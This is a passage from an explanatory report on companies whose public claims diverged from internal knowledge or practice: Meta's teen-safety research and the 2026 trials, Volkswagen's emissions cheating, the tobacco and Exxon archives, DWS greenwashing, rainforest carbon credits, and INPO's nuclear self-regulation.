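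Facebook replied that it had disclosed cross-check in 2018 and that a second review prevents mistakes. Both points are fair, and wrongly deleting a president's post or a famous news photograph does more damage than deleting someone's holiday photo by mistake. But the 2018 disclosure did not reveal the program's size or the missing reviews. In 2021 the company told its Oversight Board, a body it funds to review its decisions, that cross-check affected only a small number of decisions. The board later complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming, and in 2022 it concluded that the program served business interests more than the company's stated principles.

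This was a policy-practice gap, and employees had described it in writing two years before the public learned of it.

### What Congress heard about teenagers

In March 2021 Zuckerberg told a House committee that, according to research he had seen, using social apps to connect with people could be good for mental health. Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified to the Senate later that year. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out their statements along with internal documents that state attorneys general collected for a lawsuit.

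| What the company said | What employees wrote |
|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, 2021: social apps can benefit mental health | Slide, 2019: Instagram makes body image worse for one in three teenage girls |
| Davis, 2021: "I disagree with calling our products addictive" | Presentation, 2019: "addiction is common on IG", especially among older teenage girls |
| Mosseri, 2021: he did not believe research suggested the products were addictive | Email to Zuckerberg, copied to Mosseri, 2019: statistics on problematic use |
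| Statement to the BBC, 2018: wanting something to be addictive played no part in design | Undated remark: "our product exploits weaknesses in the human psychology" |

The best-known of these findings, that Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls, applies only to girls who already had a problem with body image. It came from a 2019 survey that asked more than 22,000 users in six countries whether they had recently had any of 12 problems, such as loneliness or anxiety, and whether Instagram had made the problem better, worse or neither. Of the teenage girls who reported a problem with body image, 32 percent said Instagram made it worse, about 22 percent said it made it better, and the rest said it made no difference. Facebook's own researchers had overstated this result in the slide's heading. On the other 11 problems, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped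 than said it hurt.

Another study surveyed about 2,500 American and British teenagers. Of those who reported suicidal thoughts, 13 percent in Britain and 6 percent in the United States traced them to Instagram, though people are often wrong about why they feel bad. Facebook pointed out that these teenagers were about 1 percent of everyone surveyed. It also said that some of its research involved only 40 teenagers and that none of these studies measured cause and effect.

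These are good reasons not to conclude that Instagram causes depression, but they are a weaker defense of what Zuckerberg told Congress. He disclosed the research selectively, mentioning the benefits but leaving out the finding on body image, although the company had some evidence of the same kind for both. When two senators asked for the company's internal research in August 2021, it did not provide the studies.

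Meta argued in court that "social media addiction" is not a recognized diagnosis, that the science is uncertain, and that some of its statements were opinions. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers replied that an ordinary listener could take the denials to mean that the apps were not designed to make teenagers use them compulsively. She decided only that a jury could find the statements untrue, and did not rule on whether they were. Some of the employees' remarks are also weak evidence, because calling an app "a drug" in a chat with colleagues does not measure its effects. Zuckerberg's testimony is harder to dismiss, because he said yes under oath when asked whether Meta knew that problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

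### Arturo Béjar's survey

Arturo Béjar ran a Facebook engineering group called Protect and Care from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant on well-being at Instagram from 2019 to 2021. In November 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee about an Instagram survey that asked users what had happened to them on the app in the past seven days. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13 percent said they had received unwanted sexual advances. Béjar had emailed findings like these to Zuckerberg and other executives in October 2021, and says Zuckerberg never answered.

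Meta's public reports measured "prevalence", the share of all views that went to content breaking the company's rules. For bullying on Instagram in 2021, prevalence was about 0.05 percent, yet more than a quarter of surveyed users said they had seen bullying within a week.

Both numbers could be right. If 0.05 percent of views are of bullying, and these are spread evenly, someone who views 100 posts a week has about a 5 percent chance of seeing some that week, and someone who views 1,000 has a 39 percent chance. Prevalence helps a company judge how well its filters work, but a parent would rather know how many children encounter bullying. The published figure made that number easy to underestimate.

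Meta said that it used both surveys and enforcement figures and that they do not conflict. Surveys do pick up things that break no rule, such as a clumsy compliment. But enforcement figures leave out unwanted messages that the company's rules allow or its software misses, because the company can't remove them. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court (2026), in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, held that Meta's public reports did not adequately disclose the risks to young users. The court accepted an expert's view that the reports assess how well Meta deals with the problems it can detect, not how common problems are. The reports were also hard to find, with no direct link from Meta's home page.

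### The study of people who stopped using Facebook

In late 2019 Meta began a study with the survey firm Nielsen, called Project Mercury, on the effects of giving up Facebook. Lawyers for American school districts described it in a November 2025 court filing. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project and did not publish the results. One employee wrote that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that keeping quiet would be like tobacco companies "knowing cigs were bad and then keeping that info to themselves".

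Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the method was flawed. According to LegalReader, he called the study a pilot to test whether the researchers could overcome expectation effects, and said it had failed. People who have read for years that Facebook is bad for them may feel better after quitting because they expect to. The objection is serious because there is no placebo for a week without Facebook, so everyone in such a study knows which group they are in.

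Independent experiments have the same weakness but are at least public. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018 and found a small improvement in well-being. A later study, run with Meta's cooperation, had some of about 35,000 users stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook improved their emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move the average person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. If Mercury found something similar, Meta hid a modest benefit from quitting, not proof that its product makes people ill. The employee's comparison with tobacco fits the alleged secrecy much better than it fits the size of the harm.

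The filing also alleges that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. A one-week pilot would not have made that statement false, but a candid answer would have mentioned that the company had tried to measure harm and stopped. Stone said that the lawyers relied on "cherry-picked quotes". The lawyers were writing to win a case, so they probably did pick the most damaging ones.

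### The trials of 2026

A company can put such quotations in context at trial. Meta lost three jury trials in 2026 and settled another after it had begun.

| Case | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, on child safety | Jury awarded $375 million in March; judge added $567 million and ordered changes to the apps in August | Meta said it would appeal |
| A young woman in Los Angeles, against Meta and YouTube | Jury awarded $6 million | Trial judge upheld the verdict; both companies appealed in July |
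| 47 states, on teenagers' mental health | Meta agreed in August to pay $17 billion and add safety features | Judge approved the deal |
| New Mexico, on privacy and content rules | Jury found 26 of 29 statements misleading in September; judge set a $25 billion penalty in October | Meta said it expected to win on appeal |

In Los Angeles, the companies blamed the plaintiff's difficult upbringing for her mental health problems and denied that social media is clinically addictive, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. The jury found that the companies were negligent and had failed to warn users, Law Commentary reports. The states' settlement with Meta sets daily time limits for children and ends notifications during school hours, according to Ortutay (2026), *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The settlement came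 about a week into the states' trial, so the jury in that case never ruled on what Davis and Mosseri had told Congress.

The largest penalty was for statements made between 2010 and 2021 on subjects including data, hate speech and equal enforcement of the rules, according to The Dispute Index. Judge Francis Mathew found that Facebook kept making promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them. For example, Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that Facebook had promised to tell users when apps misused their data but did so for only two apps out of thousands.

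The size of the penalty is a poor measure of how much deception there was, because the jury multiplied each misleading statement by its possible audience to get more than 43 million violations in a state of 2.1 million people. Meta objects that New Mexico never proved that any consumer was misled. Legal experts interviewed for *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) said the company has a strong argument for a reduction. The jury in the child safety case had a stricter instruction, which was to estimate how many people under 18 used the apps because they were not properly informed of the risks, or would not have used them if they had been. It settled on 75,000.

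Whether the apps cause mental illness remains disputed. Three scientists testified for Meta that studies do not definitively establish that they do. Judge Bryan Biedscheid thought their approach was too restrictive and preferred a state expert, who estimated that 21 percent of New Mexico's children with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. The expert based that estimate on a review of the medical literature and a 2023 survey of students, adjusting for other influences the survey covered. It is hard to tell from a single year's survey whether social media made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers turned to social media. The estimate also covers social media in general, and more American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok every day than Instagram.

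The judge did not need scientific certainty, because New Mexico law requires only that a cause be a significant link to the harm. The scientists and the court could therefore both be right by their own standards. The charge that Meta misled people does not depend on whether the harm is proven, because a company can mislead the public by denying that it has evidence of a possible danger, even if the danger turns out to be small.

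### Researchers who advised and executives who decided

Nothing in the documents suggests that Meta's researchers were there for show. They investigated awkward questions and recorded what they found. In 2019 they tested what Instagram recommended to suspected "groomers", adults who approach children for sex, and found that 26 percent of the recommended accounts belonged to teenagers. In October 2020 an employee wrote that "People You May Know", which suggests new contacts, was responsible for 80 percent of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors.

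Other people decided whether to act on such findings, and doing so often cost money. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, which depends on how long people stay on its platforms. A diagram in a May 2020 presentation linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent. A researcher who recommended sending teenagers fewer notifications was therefore proposing a change that would cost the company money.

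Zuckerberg decided some of these questions himself. In 2020 he rejected a proposal, backed by several senior colleagues, to ban camera filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. He said that people wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm. That might have been reasonable, since an executive shouldn't accept every suggestion from a safety team. But the company asked for evidence of harm before it would remove a feature, without asking for evidence that the feature was safe. Meta says it does ban filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery.

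Instagram tested hiding "like" counts. The tests did not show that this made teenagers feel better, but the company introduced it as an option anyway. In internal discussions, executives had noted that the press and parents would take it as a sign that Instagram cared about its users. The research had so little influence that Instagram could go ahead with a measure because it looked good, without evidence that it worked. The researchers were in much the same position as a well-funded ethics office that cannot veto decisions.

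Meta has made some changes that probably hurt its business, such as introducing restricted accounts for teenagers in 2024. By then dozens of states had sued the company, so it is hard to tell how much its own research influenced these changes.

### Whether Meta stopped asking

A company that never studies a danger has no damaging research that could leak. Firms in Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwashing avoid tracking their results for a similar reason, and the law can strengthen that motive. New Mexico's public nuisance statute, for example, applies only to someone who acts "knowingly", so internal research can become evidence against the company. The school districts' allegations against TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube were less detailed than those against Meta, perhaps because the three companies behaved better or perhaps because they wrote less down.

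In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that after Haugen's disclosures, company lawyers had begun to screen, edit and sometimes block research on children's safety in virtual reality. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified. A teenager in an interview in Germany told researchers that strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn said that a manager ordered the researchers to delete the recording and their notes. Meta called the claims a few examples stitched together into a false story. It said that privacy law requires it to delete data collected from young children without a parent's consent, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022.

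In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings about teenagers to reduce the company's legal liability, which supports part of the employees' account. She ordered Meta to hand over some of their messages. Meta said the discussions were routine and that nobody had deleted any findings. Gonzalez Rogers also raised concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege when she approved the states' settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

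Meta continued to research teenagers' use of its products. According to an internal presentation from August 2022, which New Mexico's First Judicial District Court cited in its findings, 18.3 percent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use. In 2023 another team found that 56 percent of the teenagers it surveyed had difficulty managing their time on social media. Reuters reported in 2025 on a Meta study of 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year. Posts related to eating disorders made up 10.5 percent of what Instagram showed to those who often felt bad about their bodies, and 3.3 percent of what it showed to the others. The researchers said they could not tell whether the posts caused the feelings.

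Nobody outside Meta has a count of its studies before and after 2021, so outsiders cannot tell whether the number fell. The figure of 180 has no earlier figure to compare it with, and it leaves out any proposals the company turned down and any questions researchers no longer thought worth proposing. The evidence that lawyers became more involved in sensitive research is stronger than the evidence that the amount of research fell.

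## How cosmetic responsibility gets exposed

Frances Haugen could expose Facebook because the company had studied its own products and she was able to copy the results. Outsiders exposed other misleading claims. Engineers measured a car's exhaust, for example, and lawyers forced cigarette makers to hand over their files. Exposure sometimes took decades and did not always change what the company did.

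### Road tests of Volkswagen's diesels

Volkswagen advertised its American diesel cars as clean. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars had a "defeat device", software that recognized an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving the controls worked less well, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. The software recognized tests partly by the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory.

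The researchers who exposed Volkswagen's fraud were not looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, knew that European diesels polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, and expected American models to do better because they faced stricter limits. It hired engineers at West Virginia University to test them. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) fitted three diesel cars with portable emissions meters and drove them on California roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the limit allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit, so a diesel could evidently be clean on the road.

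The project was cheap. The university's engine research center proposed a budget of $193,662 and received $69,387, according to a presentation by CAFEE (2019). CAFEE also credits "serendipity" with a major role.

The road tests did not prove that Volkswagen was cheating. The company blamed technical problems and recalled the cars, but California's regulator tested them again and found that emissions were still too high. A single faulty part was an unlikely cause because the two Volkswagens in the road tests had different pollution controls (DieselNet, *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*). In September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation, Volkswagen admitted to using cheating software. By then it had installed the software in nearly half a million cars in the United States (Yacobucci, 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions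 Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*). Columbia Business School gives a total of 11 million vehicles.

This kind of exposure needs something outsiders can measure and a standard to compare it with. The engineers also needed access to the product, which was easy because anyone can buy or rent a car. They tested it in ordinary use, as the auditors did when they carried fake bombs through airport checkpoints. But getting a confession took a regulator with the power to block sales.

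The scandal changed how governments test cars. Within days, the EPA told manufacturers it would add checks for defeat devices and stop relying only on laboratory tests, according to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015). The European Union began requiring road tests for new models in 2017. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States that year, and it bought back or repaired most of the affected cars there.

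### How the tobacco files became public

In May 1994, Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received a box containing about 4,000 pages of internal documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. The sender called himself "Mr. Butts". Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the company, had secretly copied documents like these. Brown & Williamson sued to get the papers back, but California's courts ruled against it, and the university put them online in 1995.

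Lawsuits produced far more documents. Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross sued the cigarette companies in 1994 and used discovery, the stage before trial in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The companies produced tens of millions of pages. They tried to withhold many documents as confidential communications with lawyers, but the judge found evidence that the companies had used their lawyers to further a fraud, so he ordered them to release about 39,000 of them. The Minnesota settlement of May 1998 opened the files to the public, and a settlement with 46 other states that November required the companies to put documents online.

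Most lawsuits would not have had this result. Companies often settle on terms that keep their files secret, whereas Minnesota insisted on publication. The method also works only if a company has kept records, and Judge Kessler later found that cigarette makers had destroyed some of theirs.

The November settlement banned cigarette billboards and cartoon characters in advertisements, and companies raised prices to pay for it, which discouraged smoking. The documents made the deception much easier to prove, but companies kept selling cigarettes as "light" until a federal ban took effect in 2010, twelve years after the archives opened.

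### Exxon's forecasts

In 2015 journalists published internal memos showing that Exxon's scientists had warned executives since 1977 about potentially catastrophic global warming. The memos also contained forecasts, whose accuracy nobody systematically checked for several years.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists. They found 16 usable forecasts across 12 of these texts, and the company's own scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the forecasts. They compared each forecast with the warming that followed, up to 2019, and called it accurate if the difference was within the margin of error.

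They ran the test in two ways. The first compared the rate of warming, and the second allowed for a model that had the climate right but had been given the wrong future emissions. They also counted in two ways, because some graphs contained separate forecasts for high and low emissions.

| Forecasts consistent with later warming | Counting every forecast | Counting each graph or table once |
|---|---|---|
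| Rate of warming | 10 of 16 (63%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Warming adjusted for actual emissions | 12 of 16 (75%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

This is the source of the widely quoted range of 63 to 83 percent. On average, the forecasts predicted warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, about the same as academic and government models of the time.

A forecast with wide error bars passes this test more easily, so the researchers also calculated a skill score. A perfect forecast scores 100 percent, and one no better than assuming no warming scores zero. The company's own models averaged 72 percent on the rate of warming. The forecasts that NASA's James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

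In 2000, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough "to make reasonable predictions". His company's scientists had been making reasonable predictions for two decades, and other scientists had reached similar results. The forecasts' good results in 2019 do not prove that Raymond knew in 2000 which ones would turn out right.

ExxonMobil did not hide all of this research. Five of the 12 documents were published papers, and the company supplied one of the archives that Supran and colleagues used. But its public statements expressed much more doubt than its scientists did to their managers and other scientists. Two of the three researchers have supported campaigns to sell off shares in fossil fuel companies that deny climate change and have given expert input to lawsuits against the industry. That is a reason to check their choices,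 but they took their method for scoring forecasts from earlier work on academic models.

Dozens of American cities, counties and states have sued oil companies over what they knew about climate change. New York's case against ExxonMobil, over its statements to investors about the cost of future climate rules, failed in 2019. There is little sign that the revelations about what ExxonMobil knew changed its production.

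### The sustainability chief who was fired

DWS, a fund manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank, hired Desiree Fixler in 2020 to make it a leader in ESG (environmental, social and governance) investing. She began by asking how Wirecard, a payments company that had collapsed amid an accounting scandal, had ended up in one of DWS's ESG funds. The firm's rating tool had given Wirecard the second-highest grade for business ethics until the month it collapsed. She also told the board that the tool failed to identify companies with revenue from coal and fracking.

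DWS claimed in its annual report for 2020 that €459 billion, more than half the money it managed, had gone through "ESG integration", in which fund managers consider ESG ratings. A month earlier, DWS had concluded in an internal assessment that "only a small fraction of the investment platform" did this, according to Fox Business' *Fired executive says Deutsche Bank's DWS overstated sustainable-investing efforts*, which reprinted a Wall Street Journal article of August 1, 2021. DWS fired Fixler the day before it published the annual report. She said she was fired for being too vocal about the problems. DWS said that her office had not made enough progress, and that an outside firm had found no substance to her allegations.

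The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) opened an investigation on the day the article appeared. In 2023 DWS paid a $19 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023), DWS failed to carry out parts of its ESG policy from August 2018 until late 2021, which makes this a policy-practice gap. The $25 million in that title includes $6 million for an unrelated matter. DWS pointed out that the order found no misstatements in its financial disclosures or fund prospectuses, according to Portfolio Adviser's *DWS fined $19m by SEC in probe over ESG misstatements*.

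German prosecutors fined DWS another €25 million in April 2025. DWS had claimed to be a "leader" in ESG and called ESG "an integral part of our DNA", but prosecutors found that these claims did not match reality, according to AFP's *Deutsche Bank asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'* (2025). ESG Dive reports that they called the offense negligent, so they did not have to prove that anyone had planned to deceive investors. DWS conceded that its marketing had sometimes been "exuberant".

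The fines were small for a company of this size, but DWS had already changed its figures. Its next annual report counted €115 billion in ESG assets, 75 percent less than before, according to ETF Stream's *Fixler 'won the battle' on ESG against DWS, Robert Eccles says*. The chief executive resigned in June 2022, after police raided the company's offices. The correction gave investors a more accurate figure but did not make the investments greener. Greenpeace accused DWS of responding to the scandal by scaling back sustainable finance while still investing heavily in fossil fuels.

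Fixler spent more than 100 hours over two years helping the SEC, according to Wanamaker's *Media-First Deutsche Bank Whistleblower Denied SEC Award* (2026). American law lets the agency pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of a large penalty, which here would have been $1.9 million to $5.7 million. In April 2026 the SEC refused to pay her anything, because its rules require whistleblowers to come forward "voluntarily", meaning before investigators contact them. SEC staff had read the article and contacted Fixler the day before she filed her formal report. Her lawyers, Kohn and Yoder, appealed in May in *Petition for Review* (2026).

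The SEC reasonably argues that awards should encourage early reporting, and Fixler had waited more than four months after she was fired before the story came out. Still, the agency opened its case because of information she had given a journalist. Her appeal looks difficult, since a federal court in Washington ruled in September against a man who had also tipped off a journalist, although he had waited until an investigation was well under way (Law360, *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial of Whistleblower Award*). In May the same court had upheld the denial of an award to a woman who reported misconduct only inside her company (Bloomberg Law, *Whistleblower Who Reported Internally Loses Bid for SEC Award*, 2026). An insider who first tells her employer or the press, as many people would, can therefore lose the award.

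### Rainforest credits

In January 2023 the Guardian, the German weekly Die Zeit and the investigative group SourceMaterial reported that more than 90 percent of the rainforest carbon credits approved by Verra, the largest certifier, were worthless. Companies buy these credits to offset their emissions. Each credit is supposed to represent a tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air by a project that protected a forest.

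Nobody can observe how much forest would have disappeared without a forest carbon project, so its developers estimate it. If they predict that 1,000 hectares will disappear and only 400 do, they can sell credits for 600 hectares. But if similar unprotected forests lost only the equivalent of 500 hectares, the project saved 100, and five-sixths of its credits represent no avoided deforestation.

The journalists relied on three scientific studies that made such comparisons, two led by Thales West of the Free University of Amsterdam and one written by scientists at Cambridge. Verra, the certifier, rejected West's studies in *Patently Unreliable* and said that the Guardian had grossly misrepresented the Cambridge study, which found "some room for optimism". It also objected that the studies measured projects against deforestation in the surrounding region, which may not face the same threats.

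Verra's best evidence was that the studies disagreed. Two of them covered the same 12 projects in Brazil. According to ClimatePartner, a company that advises businesses on offsetting, West's study found less deforestation than in comparison areas at four of the projects, while the Cambridge study found less at 11. But a project can reduce deforestation and still sell far too many credits, as in the example above, so the Cambridge result does not show that Verra had approved the right number. The exact figure of 90 percent is uncertain, but the charge that developers had greatly overstated the danger to their forests is better supported. The journal Science published West's later study that August.

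The journalists did not need an insider or a leaked document because West's first study had been public since 2020. They brought it to people who do not read scientific journals. Later in 2023, Verra introduced rules that stopped developers from setting their own predictions of forest loss. Verra says it had decided on the update before the Guardian's article, so the reporting may have added pressure without causing the change.

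### What the courts said about KLM and TotalEnergies

Courts have ruled on claims that were already public. In March 2024, in a case brought by the campaign group Fossielvrij, the Amsterdam District Court found that 15 of the 19 statements it examined by the airline KLM were misleading. Some vaguely linked flying with KLM to sustainability, such as an invitation to join it in "creating a more sustainable future". Others exaggerated the benefits of alternative fuels and tree planting, which the court said reduce the harm from flying only marginally.

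KLM had already stopped using the statements, so the court did not order a correction. The airline may still advertise flights and does not have to warn passengers that flying is unsustainable, but anything it says about its climate goals must be honest and specific. In November 2025 KLM and 20 other airlines promised the European Commission that they would stop claiming that passengers could cancel out a flight's emissions by paying for climate projects, but this promise does not change how much fuel the airlines burn.

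In October 2025 a Paris court ruled against the oil company TotalEnergies in a case brought by Greenpeace France and two other groups. It found that the company had misled consumers by advertising its ambition to be a major player in the energy transition and to be carbon neutral by 2050 "together with society". Consumers could think that buying its energy helped bring about a low-carbon economy, while the company was still expanding oil and gas production. The court rejected the groups' complaints about statements on gas and biofuels. It gave TotalEnergies a month to remove the misleading claims, with a fine for each day of delay, and made it link to the judgment on its website, but did not order it to produce less oil.

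In both cases the campaigners relied on consumer law, which bans companies from misleading buyers even unintentionally, so they did not have to prove what executives knew. The same laws gave the courts little power over the business itself.

### How long exposure took

| Case | Internal knowledge or first misconduct | Exposure | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 1953: a chemist at R.J. Reynolds reviews evidence linking smoking to cancer | 1994: leak of the Brown & Williamson papers | 41 |
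| Exxon | 1977: scientists warn executives about warming | 2015: journalists publish the memos | 38 |
| Volkswagen | 2006: employees begin work on the defeat device | 2015: the company admits it | 9 |
| TotalEnergies | 2021: the company begins the campaign | 2025: judgment | 4 |
| DWS | 2018: the company fails to carry out parts of its policy | 2021: newspaper article | 3 |
| Rainforest credits | 2020: West's first study | 2023: newspaper investigation | 3 |
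| KLM | 2022 or earlier: campaigners sue over the claims | 2024: judgment | 2 or more |

The newer cases came out faster, but this does not show that companies can no longer keep secrets for long, because the table cannot yet include a deception that began in 2015 and will stay hidden for 40 years. The starting points also differ. The tobacco companies and Exxon concealed what they knew about a danger, while KLM's advertisements were always public and the delay was mostly the time it took to get a judgment.

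### The law in late 2026

The EU's directive on "empowering consumers for the green transition" began to apply on September 27, 2026. Companies may no longer call a product "eco-friendly" or "green" without proof of excellent environmental performance, or display a sustainability label that is not backed by a certification scheme or public authority. They may not call a product carbon neutral based on offsets, such as rainforest credits. A promise about the future, like TotalEnergies' goal for 2050, needs a detailed public plan with measurable targets, and an independent expert must regularly check progress. It is too early to know how strictly national authorities will enforce these rules.

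A second law, the Green Claims Directive, would have required companies to have environmental claims verified before making them. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2023 but said in June 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and negotiations stalled. The EU has also cut the number of companies that must report on sustainability, so outsiders have less information for checking claims.

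Since April 2025, Britain's competition authority has been able to fine companies that mislead consumers up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover without going to court. Canada strengthened its greenwashing law in 2024, but in 2025 its government proposed removing parts of it.

The retreat is clearest in the United States. In 2024, the SEC disbanded its climate and ESG task force, whose head had announced the DWS penalty. The agency has lost hundreds of enforcement employees in two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*. It now prioritizes fraud over technical violations, and enforcement has fallen drastically, according to the lawyer Gerald Hodgkins in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*. The DWS case was largely about a policy the company had not followed, so the agency might not bring it today.

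American companies may now be more likely to be sued by opponents of ESG than over greenwashing, according to The D&O Diary's *Deutsche Bank Asset Management Unit Pays €25M Greenwashing Fine* (2025). It reports that many companies have turned to greenhushing, or keeping quiet about their environmental efforts.

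## When industry self-regulation worked: nuclear power and chemicals compared

Regulators and journalists usually catch misleading claims years after companies make them. An industry can also promise to police its own members, and there is some evidence that this can change what companies do. The best-known success is American nuclear power. The American chemical industry tried something similar, with weaker and more mixed results.

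Both programmes followed a disaster. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and that December the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The main American chemical trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it the following year.

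### Why competitors would police each other

Firms in the same industry often share a reputation, so one firm's failure harms the rest. After Three Mile Island, a utility executive told his peers that each of them was "a hostage of every other licensee" (Taylor and Wolak 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*). Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Nuclear companies also depended on each other financially, because the federal Price-Anderson Act makes them all contribute if an accident at one plant causes very large damage.

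Chemical executives came to a similar view after Bhopal. A Dow Chemical vice president recalled realizing that even a company with the best record in the world would suffer if another company had an accident.

Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, tested whether investors saw it that way too. They studied 92 accidents that injured or killed someone at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. For each accident, they compared the share prices of other companies with chemical businesses over the next five days with the prices they would otherwise have expected. Accidents hurt other companies' share prices more after Bhopal than before it, and less once Responsible Care was in place. Accidents at member companies, in particular, did less harm to the rest of the industry.

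Responsible Care therefore seems to have given the industry what it wanted. Improved safety may be one reason, but members also gave thousands of plant tours and the trade association spent millions on advertising. This publicity might have made investors worry less about stricter laws even if the plants were as dangerous as before.

### How INPO works

INPO sends teams to every American nuclear plant to assess its equipment, procedures and managers, and how well its staff know their jobs. Some evaluators are on loan from other nuclear companies. By 2010 INPO had carried out more than 1,200 reviews, an average of over 16 per plant. It presents the results in person to the company's chief executive, with the managers in the room.

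INPO also gives each plant a grade, from one for the best to five for the worst. At a yearly meeting, its president shows the chief executives everyone's grades by name. One executive told Rees that companies with ones got a plaque and a lot of praise, while those with fours and fives had to sit through a frank discussion of their problems. "We all want to be a one," the executive said, and called the method "management by embarrassment".

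The public does not see the grades. At first, INPO sent its written evaluations to the whole industry, hoping to shame the worst plants. Rees read dozens of them and found them so tactful that he thought INPO was "pulling its punches" because chief executives were nervous about what the reports might expose them to. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, INPO's chief executive at the time of Taylor and Wolak's paper, said this made discussions more candid. That is believable, but keeping the reports private also means outsiders have to trust INPO's judgment of a plant.

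Poor INPO grades can cost members money. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, lists insurance rates among the ways INPO holds its members to account. Jack Devanney writes on his nuclear power blog that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, though a personal blog is weak evidence.

Only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, can close a plant, but INPO can put heavy pressure on a company's managers, as it did at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in the 1980s. Its evaluators reported that management was unwilling to enforce standards, and found serious problems again a year later. INPO's president wrote the chief executive a stern letter and met him privately, but the next evaluation was still bad. INPO then set up an industry panel, which criticized the senior managers so harshly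 that the company's board pushed them into early retirement. Their successors carried out INPO's reforms, and the plant's safety and reliability improved.

Taylor and Wolak present this as a case of INPO enforcing its recommendations. But the NRC had already shut Peach Bottom in March 1987, after learning that operators were sleeping on duty, so embarrassment was not the only pressure on the board. INPO has also twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which Rees called the "gorilla in the closet", and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

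INPO's directors are executives of the companies it inspects. Its founders wanted outsiders on the board, but dropped the idea because they thought the industry would not respect such a board. Ellis argues that INPO still stays independent because its chief executive comes from outside the industry, and because it works only on safety and does not speak for the industry in public. An official account from 2007 on the NRC's website calls the arrangement unique because the industry oversees INPO but has also given it ample authority to press individual members to change.

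### What a 91 percent capacity factor shows

The usual evidence for INPO's success is the industry's capacity factor, the electricity that plants produce as a share of what they could produce by running at full power all year. Nuclear plants are cheap to run once built, so their owners almost always run them when they can. The average capacity factor of American nuclear plants rose from under 50 percent in the early 1970s to almost 91 percent in 2010.

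Capacity factor partly reflects safety, because frequent breakdowns lower it and can be dangerous. But an owner can also raise it by putting off a repair, and Taylor and Wolak raise this concern themselves. When they wrote, wholesale electricity usually sold for $50 to $60 a megawatt-hour, and a nuclear plant's running costs were about $15. In Texas in the summer of 2011, the price reached $3,000. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt plant earns almost $3 million an hour above its running costs. It earns about $40,000 in a normal hour, so an owner with a doubtful valve would have a strong reason to delay the repair until the weather cooled.

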